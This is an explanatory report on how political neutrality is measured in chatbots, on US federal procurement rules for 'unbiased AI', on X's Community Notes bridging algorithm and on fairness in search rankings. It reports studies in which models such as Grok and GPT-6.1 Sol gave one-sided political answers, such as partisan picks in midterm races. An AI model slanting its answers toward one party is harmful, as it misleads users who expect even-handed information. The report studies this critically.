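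The viewpoints came from 1,208 Americans, who wrote short statements of their views and voted on one another's. A clustering program then grouped people who voted alike. Each participant also rated, from 1 to 5, how well a model's answer represented their perspective. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group that holds it gives the answer an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented".

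One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. PARETO divided people into two sides on this choice, but the clustering program found six viewpoints. The largest group, about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and another group, about 5%, wanted some regulation while affirming gun rights. An answer that represented only those two groups would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate coverage weighted by group size, which would be 0.66 for the same answer.

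Across 60 questions, the eight models tested had average viewpoint coverage scores between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, seven of the eight models scored worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding threshold, since people who share a view don't all agree on whether a text represents it. High coverage is not always desirable, either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if many people would agree with it. The 9% of Americans who thought the measles vaccine unsafe might form their own group, and a model would then score higher for satisfying them. Wu and Bodhwani raise the opposite problem, that an answer can contain many viewpoints that hardly anyone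 in the relevant population holds.

Seven of the models were also in the study of perceived slant. Among these, models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models this could easily be chance. The invented answers below illustrate a plausible reason for the correlation.

### Distance from the parties in Sweden

The Swedish study from the last section, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, places models among eight parties instead of two. A team led by Chalmers University of Technology combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a letter to the editor. For each combination, they asked each of six models for a neutrally framed version, a version in favour and a version against, which produced about 148,000 texts.

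Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the stance of each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The team averaged these ratings for the neutrally framed requests and compared them with the parties' answers in online voter guides, which use the same scale without a zero. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points. The differences between parties were not statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that no model clearly prefers a party.

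The distances are also hard to interpret because a model that was neutral on every issue would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whichever way that party leaned. The model would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 for each issue the party answered mildly and 2 for each issue it answered strongly. This matters most for ChatGPT's model, which wrote mostly neutral text on most issues.

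The neutral requests may not have been entirely neutral either. In the paper's example, the model had to write an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. To a large extent, the scale probably measured the models' willingness to argue for whatever the request mentioned. Grok was an exception, opposing the third gender (−0.46) and strongly supporting the repeal (+1.92). It was also well to the right of the others on migration and crime.

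What counts as the political middle depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents its result as reassuring, but in a similar study in the United States, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The researchers suggest that this is because Sweden is generally further to the left. If so, a text that is centrist in Sweden could be left-wing in the United States.

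ChatGPT's model gave almost exclusively left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test and mostly neutral text in a test in Sweden within a few months of it. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed in language, tasks and possibly the version of the model. But they show that a single score can establish little about a model.

### A bland answer and a crowded one

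Suppose a user asks whether the government should offer school vouchers, and a chatbot replies: "School vouchers are a complex issue on which thoughtful people disagree. Some families value them and others have concerns. The right policy depends on what a community cares about most."

This answer would pass both tests, because people asked which party it favours would have nothing to point to and the Swedish classifier would rate it 0. It would probably fail OvertonBench completely, because a supporter of vouchers would not find her view "mostly represented" by the words "some families value them", and neither would any other group. The result of a paired test could depend on whether Claude or GPT-5 was grading.

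Suppose a survey finds five viewpoints on vouchers. One group wants them for everyone, and another wants them only for poor families. The other three oppose them, one because they take money from public schools, one because they fund religious teaching, and one because private schools turn away disabled children. An answer with a good paragraph on each viewpoint could reach the maximum coverage of 1.0, but three of its five paragraphs would argue against vouchers, and many readers would say that it favours the Democrats. Cutting one of those three would give each side two paragraphs but leave out one group's viewpoint.

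Approval ratings would distinguish the two answers differently. Both sides would probably rate the bland answer equally low, as they might a refusal. Opponents would like the crowded answer more than supporters would. A plain two-sided answer might well get higher ratings than either, even though it would only partly cover the five viewpoints.

| Test | Who judges | What gets the best score |
|---|---|---|
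| Anthropic's paired prompts | An AI grader | Equally good help for users on opposite sides |
| OpenAI's evaluation | An AI grader | None of the five faults |
| Perceived slant | Members of the public | An answer that seems to favour neither party |
| OvertonBench | People grouped by viewpoint | An answer in which every group finds its view |
| The Swedish study | An AI grader | No official target; 0 means neutral text |
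| Maximum equal approval | People on each side of the issue | The highest approval that the sides share equally |

### The executive order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, but not what companies offer the public. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that nobody was sure how companies could comply. OpenAI had just published its evaluation, and Anthropic published its own in November, as the administration stepped up what Fortune (2025) called its campaign against "woke AI".

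On 11 December 2025, Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance to agencies in memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the order's two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

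Under the US federal rule's "ideological neutrality" principle, models must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by" or "readily accessible" to the user.

The ban on encoding judgments requires neutrality of aim, because it applies only to what developers do intentionally. It has the weakness Patten identified, since a developer with no political purpose could produce a slanted model without breaking this part of the rule.

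The exception covers two situations. Under the first, the model may write the best case against a carbon tax if an official asks for it. The second resembles the approximation that Fisher and colleagues call transparency, in which the developer keeps the slant and discloses it. A company could arguably instruct its model to favour one side's framing, publish the instruction, and say that the judgment was readily accessible. But the general ban on manipulating responses has no such exception, and the memorandum does not explain how to reconcile the two sentences.

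Agencies have to ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

A vendor could supply all four without ever testing for political bias. An agency may ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, including system prompts, content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of bias evaluations. As an example of such an evaluation, the memorandum gives testing pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic does. The memorandum doesn't set a passing score, and it advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

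Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the memorandum, contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that the government can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the director extends it.

### The Department of Energy's version

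The Department of Energy turned the federal rule into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers. The letter quotes the original principles, but the clause for contractors to sign has its own definition, under which the system's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint.

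This is a much broader promise. It does not refer to dogmas, and a contractor could break it unintentionally. Default responses must not "promote or disadvantage" any viewpoint, which sounds like neutrality of effect. The clause allows one-sided replies when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, but it has no exception for slant the developer has disclosed.

Read literally, the promise is incompatible with the clause's other principle. A truthful reply about the measles vaccine disadvantages the viewpoint that the vaccine is dangerous. The department presumably doesn't want its systems to be neutral about the vaccine's safety, but the clause covers "any" viewpoint, not just those on questions of value.

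Contractors must test for systematic bias using test suites that the government defines or approves, with pairs of prompts where feasible. They must repeat the checks at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule. If the government "reasonably determines" that a contractor has failed, it can demand a correction plan, then withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions or end the contract. The department has so far left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories, because it is still working out how to apply the rule to research.

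### What could prove a breach

Under the memorandum's rule on encoding judgments, an agency would need evidence of intent, most likely from system prompts, training instructions and statements by the people in charge. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, says Elon Musk has stated that he wants Grok to be more in line with his own political views. If xAI trained Grok with that aim, it would look like intentional encoding, though the company could reply that Musk's views are publicly known.

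Published intentions can be ambiguous too. Anthropic has trained Claude to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Some people would call this neutrality and others an ideological judgment about what deserves respect.

A model's replies are poor evidence of what its developer intended. The training data or the people who rate replies can make a model lean left without anyone at the company wanting it to. So the Washington Post's results would not prove that OpenAI had broken the memorandum's rule on encoding, even if every answer had leaned the same way.

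They would count for more under the Department of Energy's clause, which covers any systematic favouring. Even there, the official's choice of test matters. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on an experiment by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. Convovo told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

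These results look like plain partisanship, but both companies could argue that the judgment was "prompted" because the user demanded it, and that a model told not to hedge isn't showing its default behaviour. However, the user did not ask for a Democrat or a Republican, so the choice of party came from the model. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is weaker for a federal buyer, since agencies often get models through other companies' software.

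A high score would not be enough to show that a vendor's model is neutral either. Suppose a model passes 98% of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, so that 27 fail. If 20 of the failures shortchange conservatives and seven shortchange liberals, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, which would be some sign of a systematic lean despite the excellent score.

*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a co-author of the slant study, criticizes the federal mandate for not defining ideological bias or explaining how to measure it or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The memorandum only partly answers this criticism. It suggests a kind of test but doesn't specify which sides to compare, which questions to ask, or how large a gap is acceptable. Officials could therefore choose evidence that fits their opinion of a vendor, citing the forced choices between candidates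 against it or the vendor's own evaluation in its favor. According to Schaul, some Democrats already fear that the order will tilt AI to the right.

An agency could reduce this discretion without a new rule, because the Department of Energy's clause already lets the government define the test suites. It could publish a list of questions, name the sides on each, and state the largest difference in approval or quality of help that it would accept. GPT's default replies in PARETO averaged 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals. That difference of 0.12 would breach a published limit of 0.10 but not one of 0.15, and vendors would know the limit before they signed.

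## Community Notes on X

X, formerly Twitter, already publishes numerical limits of this kind, but applies them to notes its users write. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers draft short corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Researchers call this bridging. X releases the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can study the rule in far more detail than they can a chatbot.

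Under the 2021 pilot's simpler rule, at least 84% of a note's raters had to find it helpful. A camp that supplied nearly all the raters could reach that figure alone. X switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines this change.

### How a note comes to be shown

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then tries to separate approval that comes from sharing the note's viewpoint from approval that doesn't. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

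predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

| Part | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Overall mean, μ | How favourable ratings are in general |
| Rater term, i_u | How generous this rater is |
| Note term, i_n | How helpful people find the note, whatever their viewpoint |
| Rater factor times note factor, f_u × f_n | How well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's |

The product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

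Every hour, the program looks for the values that best reproduce people's ratings. It fits about nine million values, for some three million notes and 1.5 million raters. It penalizes large values, five times more heavily for the mean and the two terms than for the factors. As a result, when either a shared viewpoint or general helpfulness could explain a note's approval, the program tends to attribute the approval to the viewpoint.

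A note currently needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as having sufficiently more helpful than unhelpful ratings. X waits briefly before displaying a successful note and keeps rescoring it until two weeks after its author submitted it. A displayed note can disappear during that time.

### A popular note that fails

Suppose that 80% of raters have a factor of +1, 20% have a factor of −1, and the overall mean and all rater terms are zero. Note A has a note term of 0.5 and a factor of 0. Note B has a note term of 0.2 and a factor of 0.7.

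| | Raters at +1 (80%) | Raters at −1 (20%) | Average of all raters | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.2 |

(Nobody can give a rating of −0.5, but nothing in the formula keeps predictions between 0 and 1.)

B has the higher raw average because the larger camp rates it highly. Under X's rule, A wins because it passes both limits, while B fails both. The note term here equals the average of the two camps' ratings, with each camp weighted equally regardless of size. In that respect, bridging resembles maximum equal approval, which also ignores the size of each camp.

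The two rules can still disagree. A note C with a term of 0.45 and a factor of 0.4 would score 0.85 with raters at one end of the scale (+1) and 0.05 with raters at the other (−1), while a note D with a term of 0.38 and a factor of 0 would score 0.38 with both. C is within both limits and D isn't, although D has the higher minimum score and equal approval from both camps. Few raters are as far out as +1 or −1, since Laprevotte counts anyone beyond 0.35 as being at the far end. With raters at +0.35 and −0.35, C would score 0.59 and 0.31, so the gap is smaller but C's lower score is still below D's 0.38.

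### Waiting for more ratings

The penalty on note terms also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note with ten ratings needs an average rating of 0.76, adjusted for the raters' generosity and viewpoints, to reach the 0.40 threshold, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44.

This protects readers from notes that only a few of the writer's friends liked, but it also keeps many notes from being shown. Laprevotte reconstructed the main model and found 529,847 notes that had passed every check except the one on the note term. About a third of them already had good enough ratings and only needed more ratings like those. Many will never get them, because 69% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after the third day.

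Since late 2025, X has run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes going further by publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, adding this rule to X's existing rule would have increased the number of displayed notes by 39%. Randomly selected raters liked the additional notes about as much as those that only X's rule published. But five colluding accounts could get 18% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4%.

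### Sides inferred from ratings

Community Notes infers the two sides from contributors' ratings alone, and X never asks them about their politics. The algorithm places people who rate the same notes similarly near each other and finds the division that best explains the ratings.

This division is largely the familiar political one. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the legislators they follow, and compared the results with the algorithm's factors. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 95% of notes on posts by Democrats had factors on the other. The factors also matched the main political division in the other countries, though in Japan and Brazil that division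 partly concerned attitudes to elites.

X infers the sides, so it doesn't have to define them for each country, and people can't gain influence simply by misreporting theirs. But they can build up a misleading record. Laprevotte cites research in which accounts manipulated the algorithm by feigning agreement across party lines.

A more basic difficulty is that the main model gives each rater a single position across all subjects, but many people, like those in the PARETO survey, side with different camps on different issues. For example, a contributor might usually rate like other conservatives but support gun control. If she approves of a note that helps the case for gun control, her rating looks like agreement from the other side, although she is on the same side as the note's other supporters on this issue. X also runs separate models for some topics and groups, but each still uses a single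 factor.

### A second line of division

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one factor is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two factors for each rater and note. The first again appeared to separate left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and about Ukraine had the most extreme scores on it.

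Adding factors to a model always improves its fit to the data it was trained on, so the test used ratings the model had not seen. A second factor reduced the prediction error by 6%, and a third by only 0.3%. With randomly shuffled ratings, a second factor did not help.

They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on those two subjects. The second factor improved these predictions more than the first did, so people do seem to carry a second viewpoint from one subject to another. It is less certain that this viewpoint is trust in institutions, since nobody asked the raters about this, and part of it may reflect region or language.

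Suppose half the people in each party trust health agencies, and a note citing one scores 0.8 with them and 0 with everyone else. The note averages 0.4 in both parties, the same as a note that everyone rates 0.4. A model that accounts only for left-right differences can't distinguish the two notes, even though only people who trust health agencies approve of the first.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. Of these, X had published 71.5% of the notes that were least divisive on a second factor, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. X's current rule would still hide these divisive notes if its model included the second factor, because their note terms are low with either one factor or two. The second factor would, however, show that some people strongly support them.

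X would still have to decide what to do with that information. If a note must win agreement across both divisions, it has to satisfy four camps instead of two, and fewer notes will appear. If agreement across either division is enough, X will display notes that Democrats like and Republicans reject, as long as the trusting and the distrusting agree about them. X currently publishes only 0.45% of such notes. Anyone applying maximum equal approval faces the same choice.

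### How many notes appear, and when

X displays only about one in ten proposed notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined all the notes up to March 2025 and found that X had displayed 12% of those that called a post misleading. Raters had rejected another 3%, and the remaining 85% had no verdict. In the June 2026 data used by Andreou and Sirivianos, the share displayed was 10.9%. Some of the notes not displayed were no doubt wrong or unnecessary, so a low share is not a fault in itself.

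The differences between subjects are more revealing. These figures are from Andreou and Sirivianos, who sorted notes by keyword:

| Subject | Average size of left-right factor | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 0.43 | 11.3% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
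| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

The more a subject divides left from right, the smaller the share of its notes that X generally displays. Notes on Ukraine divide left from right only slightly more than notes on AI do, yet X displays a much smaller share of them, as one would expect if a second division also matters.

Elections show the same pattern. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps of three or four percentage points in Britain, France and Germany.

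These figures don't show how many of the hidden notes were accurate. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited in Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo's *Community Notes* (2025), found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never appeared. The problem continued into the 2026 midterms. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined.

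Where notes do appear, they seem to be accurate and to reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at X, cite independent studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). One rated 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, and a third put the average reduction in spread at 62%.

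Delay is the main limit on the notes' effect. In early 2025, half of the displayed notes were approved more than 15 hours after the post appeared. Bertani and colleagues cite an estimate that a post gets half of its reposts in about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving at that rate, 83% of all reposts have happened by 15 hours. A note that cuts the rest by 46% would then prevent only about 8% of the total. This rough calculation helps to explain why a study cited by Laprevotte found that introducing Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

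### Partisan raters

Contributors rate along party lines. Observational studies summarised in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) find that people disproportionately flag posts by political opponents and give higher ratings to notes from their own side. Note writers also favour their own side. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data, 71% of notes were on the same side of the left-right line as their writer, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

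This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because a conservative who sincerely believes that liberals post more falsehoods would behave the same way. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* gives better evidence of motive. It describes an account called Shadow of Ezra that made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim won approval in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day the note lost its approved status. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this Telegram channel and another.

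In Laprevotte's tests of X's existing rule, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, also found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes.

Bridging might encourage contributors to rate less tribally, since new ones earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the 2022 switch and found that contributors split less cleanly into two opposed groups afterwards, and the same was true of those active in both periods. However, the negative share of interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

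It is hard to attribute the change to the new algorithm because Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before the switch. Notes on Ukraine divide people along the second factor as well as the first, so a surge in these notes could have blurred the left-right division under any algorithm. Ten evaluators rated the later notes higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

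### Notes by AI, and other platforms

In September 2025 X let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes, though people still do all the rating. By September 2026 the number of notes displayed each day, from humans and AI together, had risen by 86%. The largest AI writer belongs to X and uses versions of Grok. According to Miller and colleagues, it wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those displayed, while its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

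It achieves this partly by not writing notes that are likely to fail. One model predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note, and others discard drafts that raters probably won't find helpful. Another deletes notes whose first few ratings are poor. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also steers the system away from divisive posts, because past raters rarely agreed about them. The first model also takes into account how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. X doesn't apply that model to the posts with the most requests for a note, but it still checks the drafts written for them.

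Better drafting doesn't resolve disagreement either. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI writer for notes on the midterms, and reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that an accurate, neutrally worded correction might still not be approved. She also points out that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Human raters limit the company's control over what appears, but they can only rate notes that somebody proposes.

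Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based on X's published algorithm. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar schemes. Citing a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board, Laprevotte reports that Meta displays only 6% of proposed notes and that the current system was found too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

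### Silence as the default

If the sides don't agree on a note, X shows the post without one. This favours the author, especially if their posts divide people by party, whichever party they support. Among posts with a proposed note, a note appeared on 3% of Elon Musk's, less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign, and 14% of those by ordinary unverified accounts.

A note is displayed only if both sides approve it, so either side can block it alone. In bargaining theory, the outcome when the parties fail to agree is called the disagreement point. Here it is having no note, which suits people who like the post. Someone who wants a false post to stand has nothing to gain from even the fairest correction. In the voucher example, both sides had something to gain from agreeing because they preferred a two-sided answer to a refusal.

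That seems to have happened in Los Angeles in June 2026. A delay in an Associated Press data feed made it appear for a minute that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. County records showed that he had received more of them than either main rival, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration called the claim false. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with a combined 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, and none of the 60 appeared. Most already had plenty of ratings, so waiting for more would not have helped.

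Requiring agreement also kept false notes from readers, since eight of the 60 said that the false claim was true. Under the old majority rule, a large enough camp of raters could have put its own version under every post. The requirement may also be why people trust the notes that do appear. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, finds that these notes seem to be widely trusted across the political spectrum. X would probably lose some of that trust if it displayed notes over one side's objections.

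But that protection helps false posts more than true ones whenever most of the blocked notes are accurate, as they were in Los Angeles. Whether withholding notes favours one party overall depends on which party's supporters post more falsehoods that their own side will defend. The number of proposed notes can't settle this, because contributors prefer to flag their opponents.

The absence of a note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate. As AI helps X correct more scams and fake images, readers may come to expect a note on anything false, and so assume that a post without one is accurate. Most readers can't see proposed notes, so a post that nobody has questioned looks the same to them as one with dozens of proposed corrections that raters disagree about.

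## Search results and social media feeds

Search engines and social media feeds show many items in order, whereas X either shows a note or hides it. People pay far more attention to the items at the top. Most readers of a short two-sided answer will get to the second paragraph, but many people who search for "school vouchers" will open one or two results and stop. Two sides can therefore have the same number of results on a page but very unequal audiences.

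### How attention falls with position

*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a rank as the fraction of users who examine the item at that rank. Researchers can measure it with eye tracking or estimate it by swapping results. A common approximation is 1/log2(rank + 1), which gives the first four results weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43.

Suppose a search returns two results that support vouchers (A) and two that oppose them (B).

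| Order | Attention to side A | Attention to side B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 64% | 36% |
| A, B, A, B | 59% | 41% |
| A, B, B, A | 56% | 44% |

No order of the results gives each side half of the attention. The first result gets 39%, so the side that has it gets at least 56%, even if its other result comes last.

A search engine can remove this advantage on average by randomising which side leads. If half of all searches return A, B, B, A and the other half B, A, A, B, each side gets 50% of the attention overall, although each user still sees a 56–44 split. Alternating A, A, B, B with B, B, A, A would give the same average but a 64–36 split for each user, so the average alone is a poor measure of neutrality. Both methods are better than the coin toss between two one-sided chatbot replies, because every user gets results from both sides.

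Users' attention may fall more steeply than these logarithmic weights imply. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which about 55% of users clicked the first result and only 3% the tenth. The weights would give the tenth result 29% as much attention as the first, but in those studies it got about 5% as many clicks.

### Five orders for the same four results

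Tiny differences in quality can produce large differences in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine three male job applicants whom 80%, 79% and 78% of employers find relevant, and three female applicants whom 77%, 76% and 75% find relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men on top and gives them 64% of the attention, for an average lead of three percentage points. (The paper describes the women's exposure as 30% lower. By its own weights, the gap between the shares is 29 percentage points, and the women's exposure is 45% lower.)

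Singh and Joachims doubt that any single definition of a fair ranking suits every use. The choice of definition matters because, according to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), different definitions lead to quite different rankings. For example, suppose that 60% of the people who search for vouchers support them and 40% oppose them. The invented figures below give the share of each side who find each result useful.

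| Result | Supporters | Opponents | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, a campaign page for vouchers | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| A2, a measured case for vouchers | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| B1, a measured case against vouchers | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B2, a campaign page against vouchers | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Suppose also that two-thirds of the researchers who study vouchers think the evidence is against them. Each definition then gives a different order:

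| Definition | Order | Attention to side A |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, blind to viewpoint | A1, A2, B1, B2 | 64% |
| Equal exposure for each side | A1, B1, B2, A2 for half of users; B1, A1, A2, B2 for the rest | 50% on average |
| Exposure in proportion to public support | A1, B1, A2, B2 | 59% (target 60%) |
| Exposure in proportion to expert opinion | B1, B2, A1, A2 | 36% (target 33%) |
| Bridging, by the lower of the two sides' scores | B1, A2, A1, B2 | 44% |

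Sorting by relevance ignores viewpoint but still favours the majority, because most of the people who judge what is useful hold the majority view. Giving each side equal exposure corrects for that, but it guarantees a side half of the attention even if all its pages are poor. Someone also has to decide which sides exist. Exposure in proportion to expert opinion resembles Wikipedia's due weight rule and has the same difficulty with questions that experts can't settle.

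Bridging puts the two measured pages first, which seems sensible. But it has no target for each side's share of attention, so side A's 44% is a by-product of the ratings. If opponents of vouchers rated A2 slightly higher, the order would become A2, B1, A1, B2, and side A's share would rise to 59%.

### Is "search neutrality" coherent?

Singh and Joachims report that search neutrality has no agreed definition, but that many people want search engines to rank results comprehensively, impartially and solely by relevance. Much of the legal dispute has been about commerce. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service in search over rivals' services.

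Sceptics, notably the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, reply that a search engine exists to favour some pages over others, so demanding that it not discriminate makes little sense. Such a demand also faces legal obstacles in the United States. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who said that the Chinese search engine Baidu had left their work out of its results. He held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's editorial judgement about what to show.

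No ranking can treat all pages alike, as the sceptics say, but it is coherent to demand that a company apply the same formula to its own services as to its rivals'. For political searches, "solely by relevance" does not determine a ranking, because somebody has to decide whose judgement of relevance counts. Even after that is decided, Singh and Joachims point out, a system can either sort results by relevance or make each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. In the voucher example, the second method would give side A 55% of the attention instead of 64%, using the same ratings.

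*Equity of Attention* (2018) proposes a similar rule for individual items, which evens out attention over many rankings. Under this rule, items get equal attention only when they are equally relevant. Equal attention is a reasonable standard for two equally good pages on a question of values, but it is a bad one when one page is sound and the other is a hoax.

### Experiments with biased rankings

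Concern about search engines and elections grew after 2015, when Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the voters' preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

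*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same method on topics unrelated to elections, with data from 2016. People without strong views had up to 15 minutes to search 30 real web pages, ranked to favour one side, the other or neither. In the experiment about artificial intelligence, the two biased groups had 246 people, and the number who chose the view their ranking favoured rose from 124 to 155, or from 50% to 63%. The paper calls this a 25% shift because it measures the increase relative to the original 124. The shifts for fracking and for whether people are born gay were 30.9% and 17.8%.

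Balanced results can change minds too. In the fracking experiment, people who saw pro- and anti-fracking results alternate moved 0.73 points against fracking on an 11-point scale, while those who saw pro-fracking results first moved 0.70 points in favour. To leave opinions unchanged, a search engine would have had to slant its results in favour of fracking.

These experiments share a lead author and don't separate two possible causes. People might give more weight to whatever comes first, or they might adopt the majority view among the pages they read. Draws and colleagues, a separate team, tried to isolate the first cause. They showed 364 people with mild views ten search results on a topic such as whether zoos should exist, always five for each side. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came first. Under the logarithmic weights, that side would get 65% of the attention.

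Seventy percent of participants changed their attitude by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ between the more and less biased orders. A follow-up analysis favoured the conclusion that order had no effect by a factor of about 8.6.

The result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Participants spread their clicks more evenly than people usually do, perhaps because they had to spend at least two minutes on the page. The main test also measured how far people moved but not in which direction, so it would have found no difference between an order that moved everybody a point towards the leading side and one that moved half of them a point each way.

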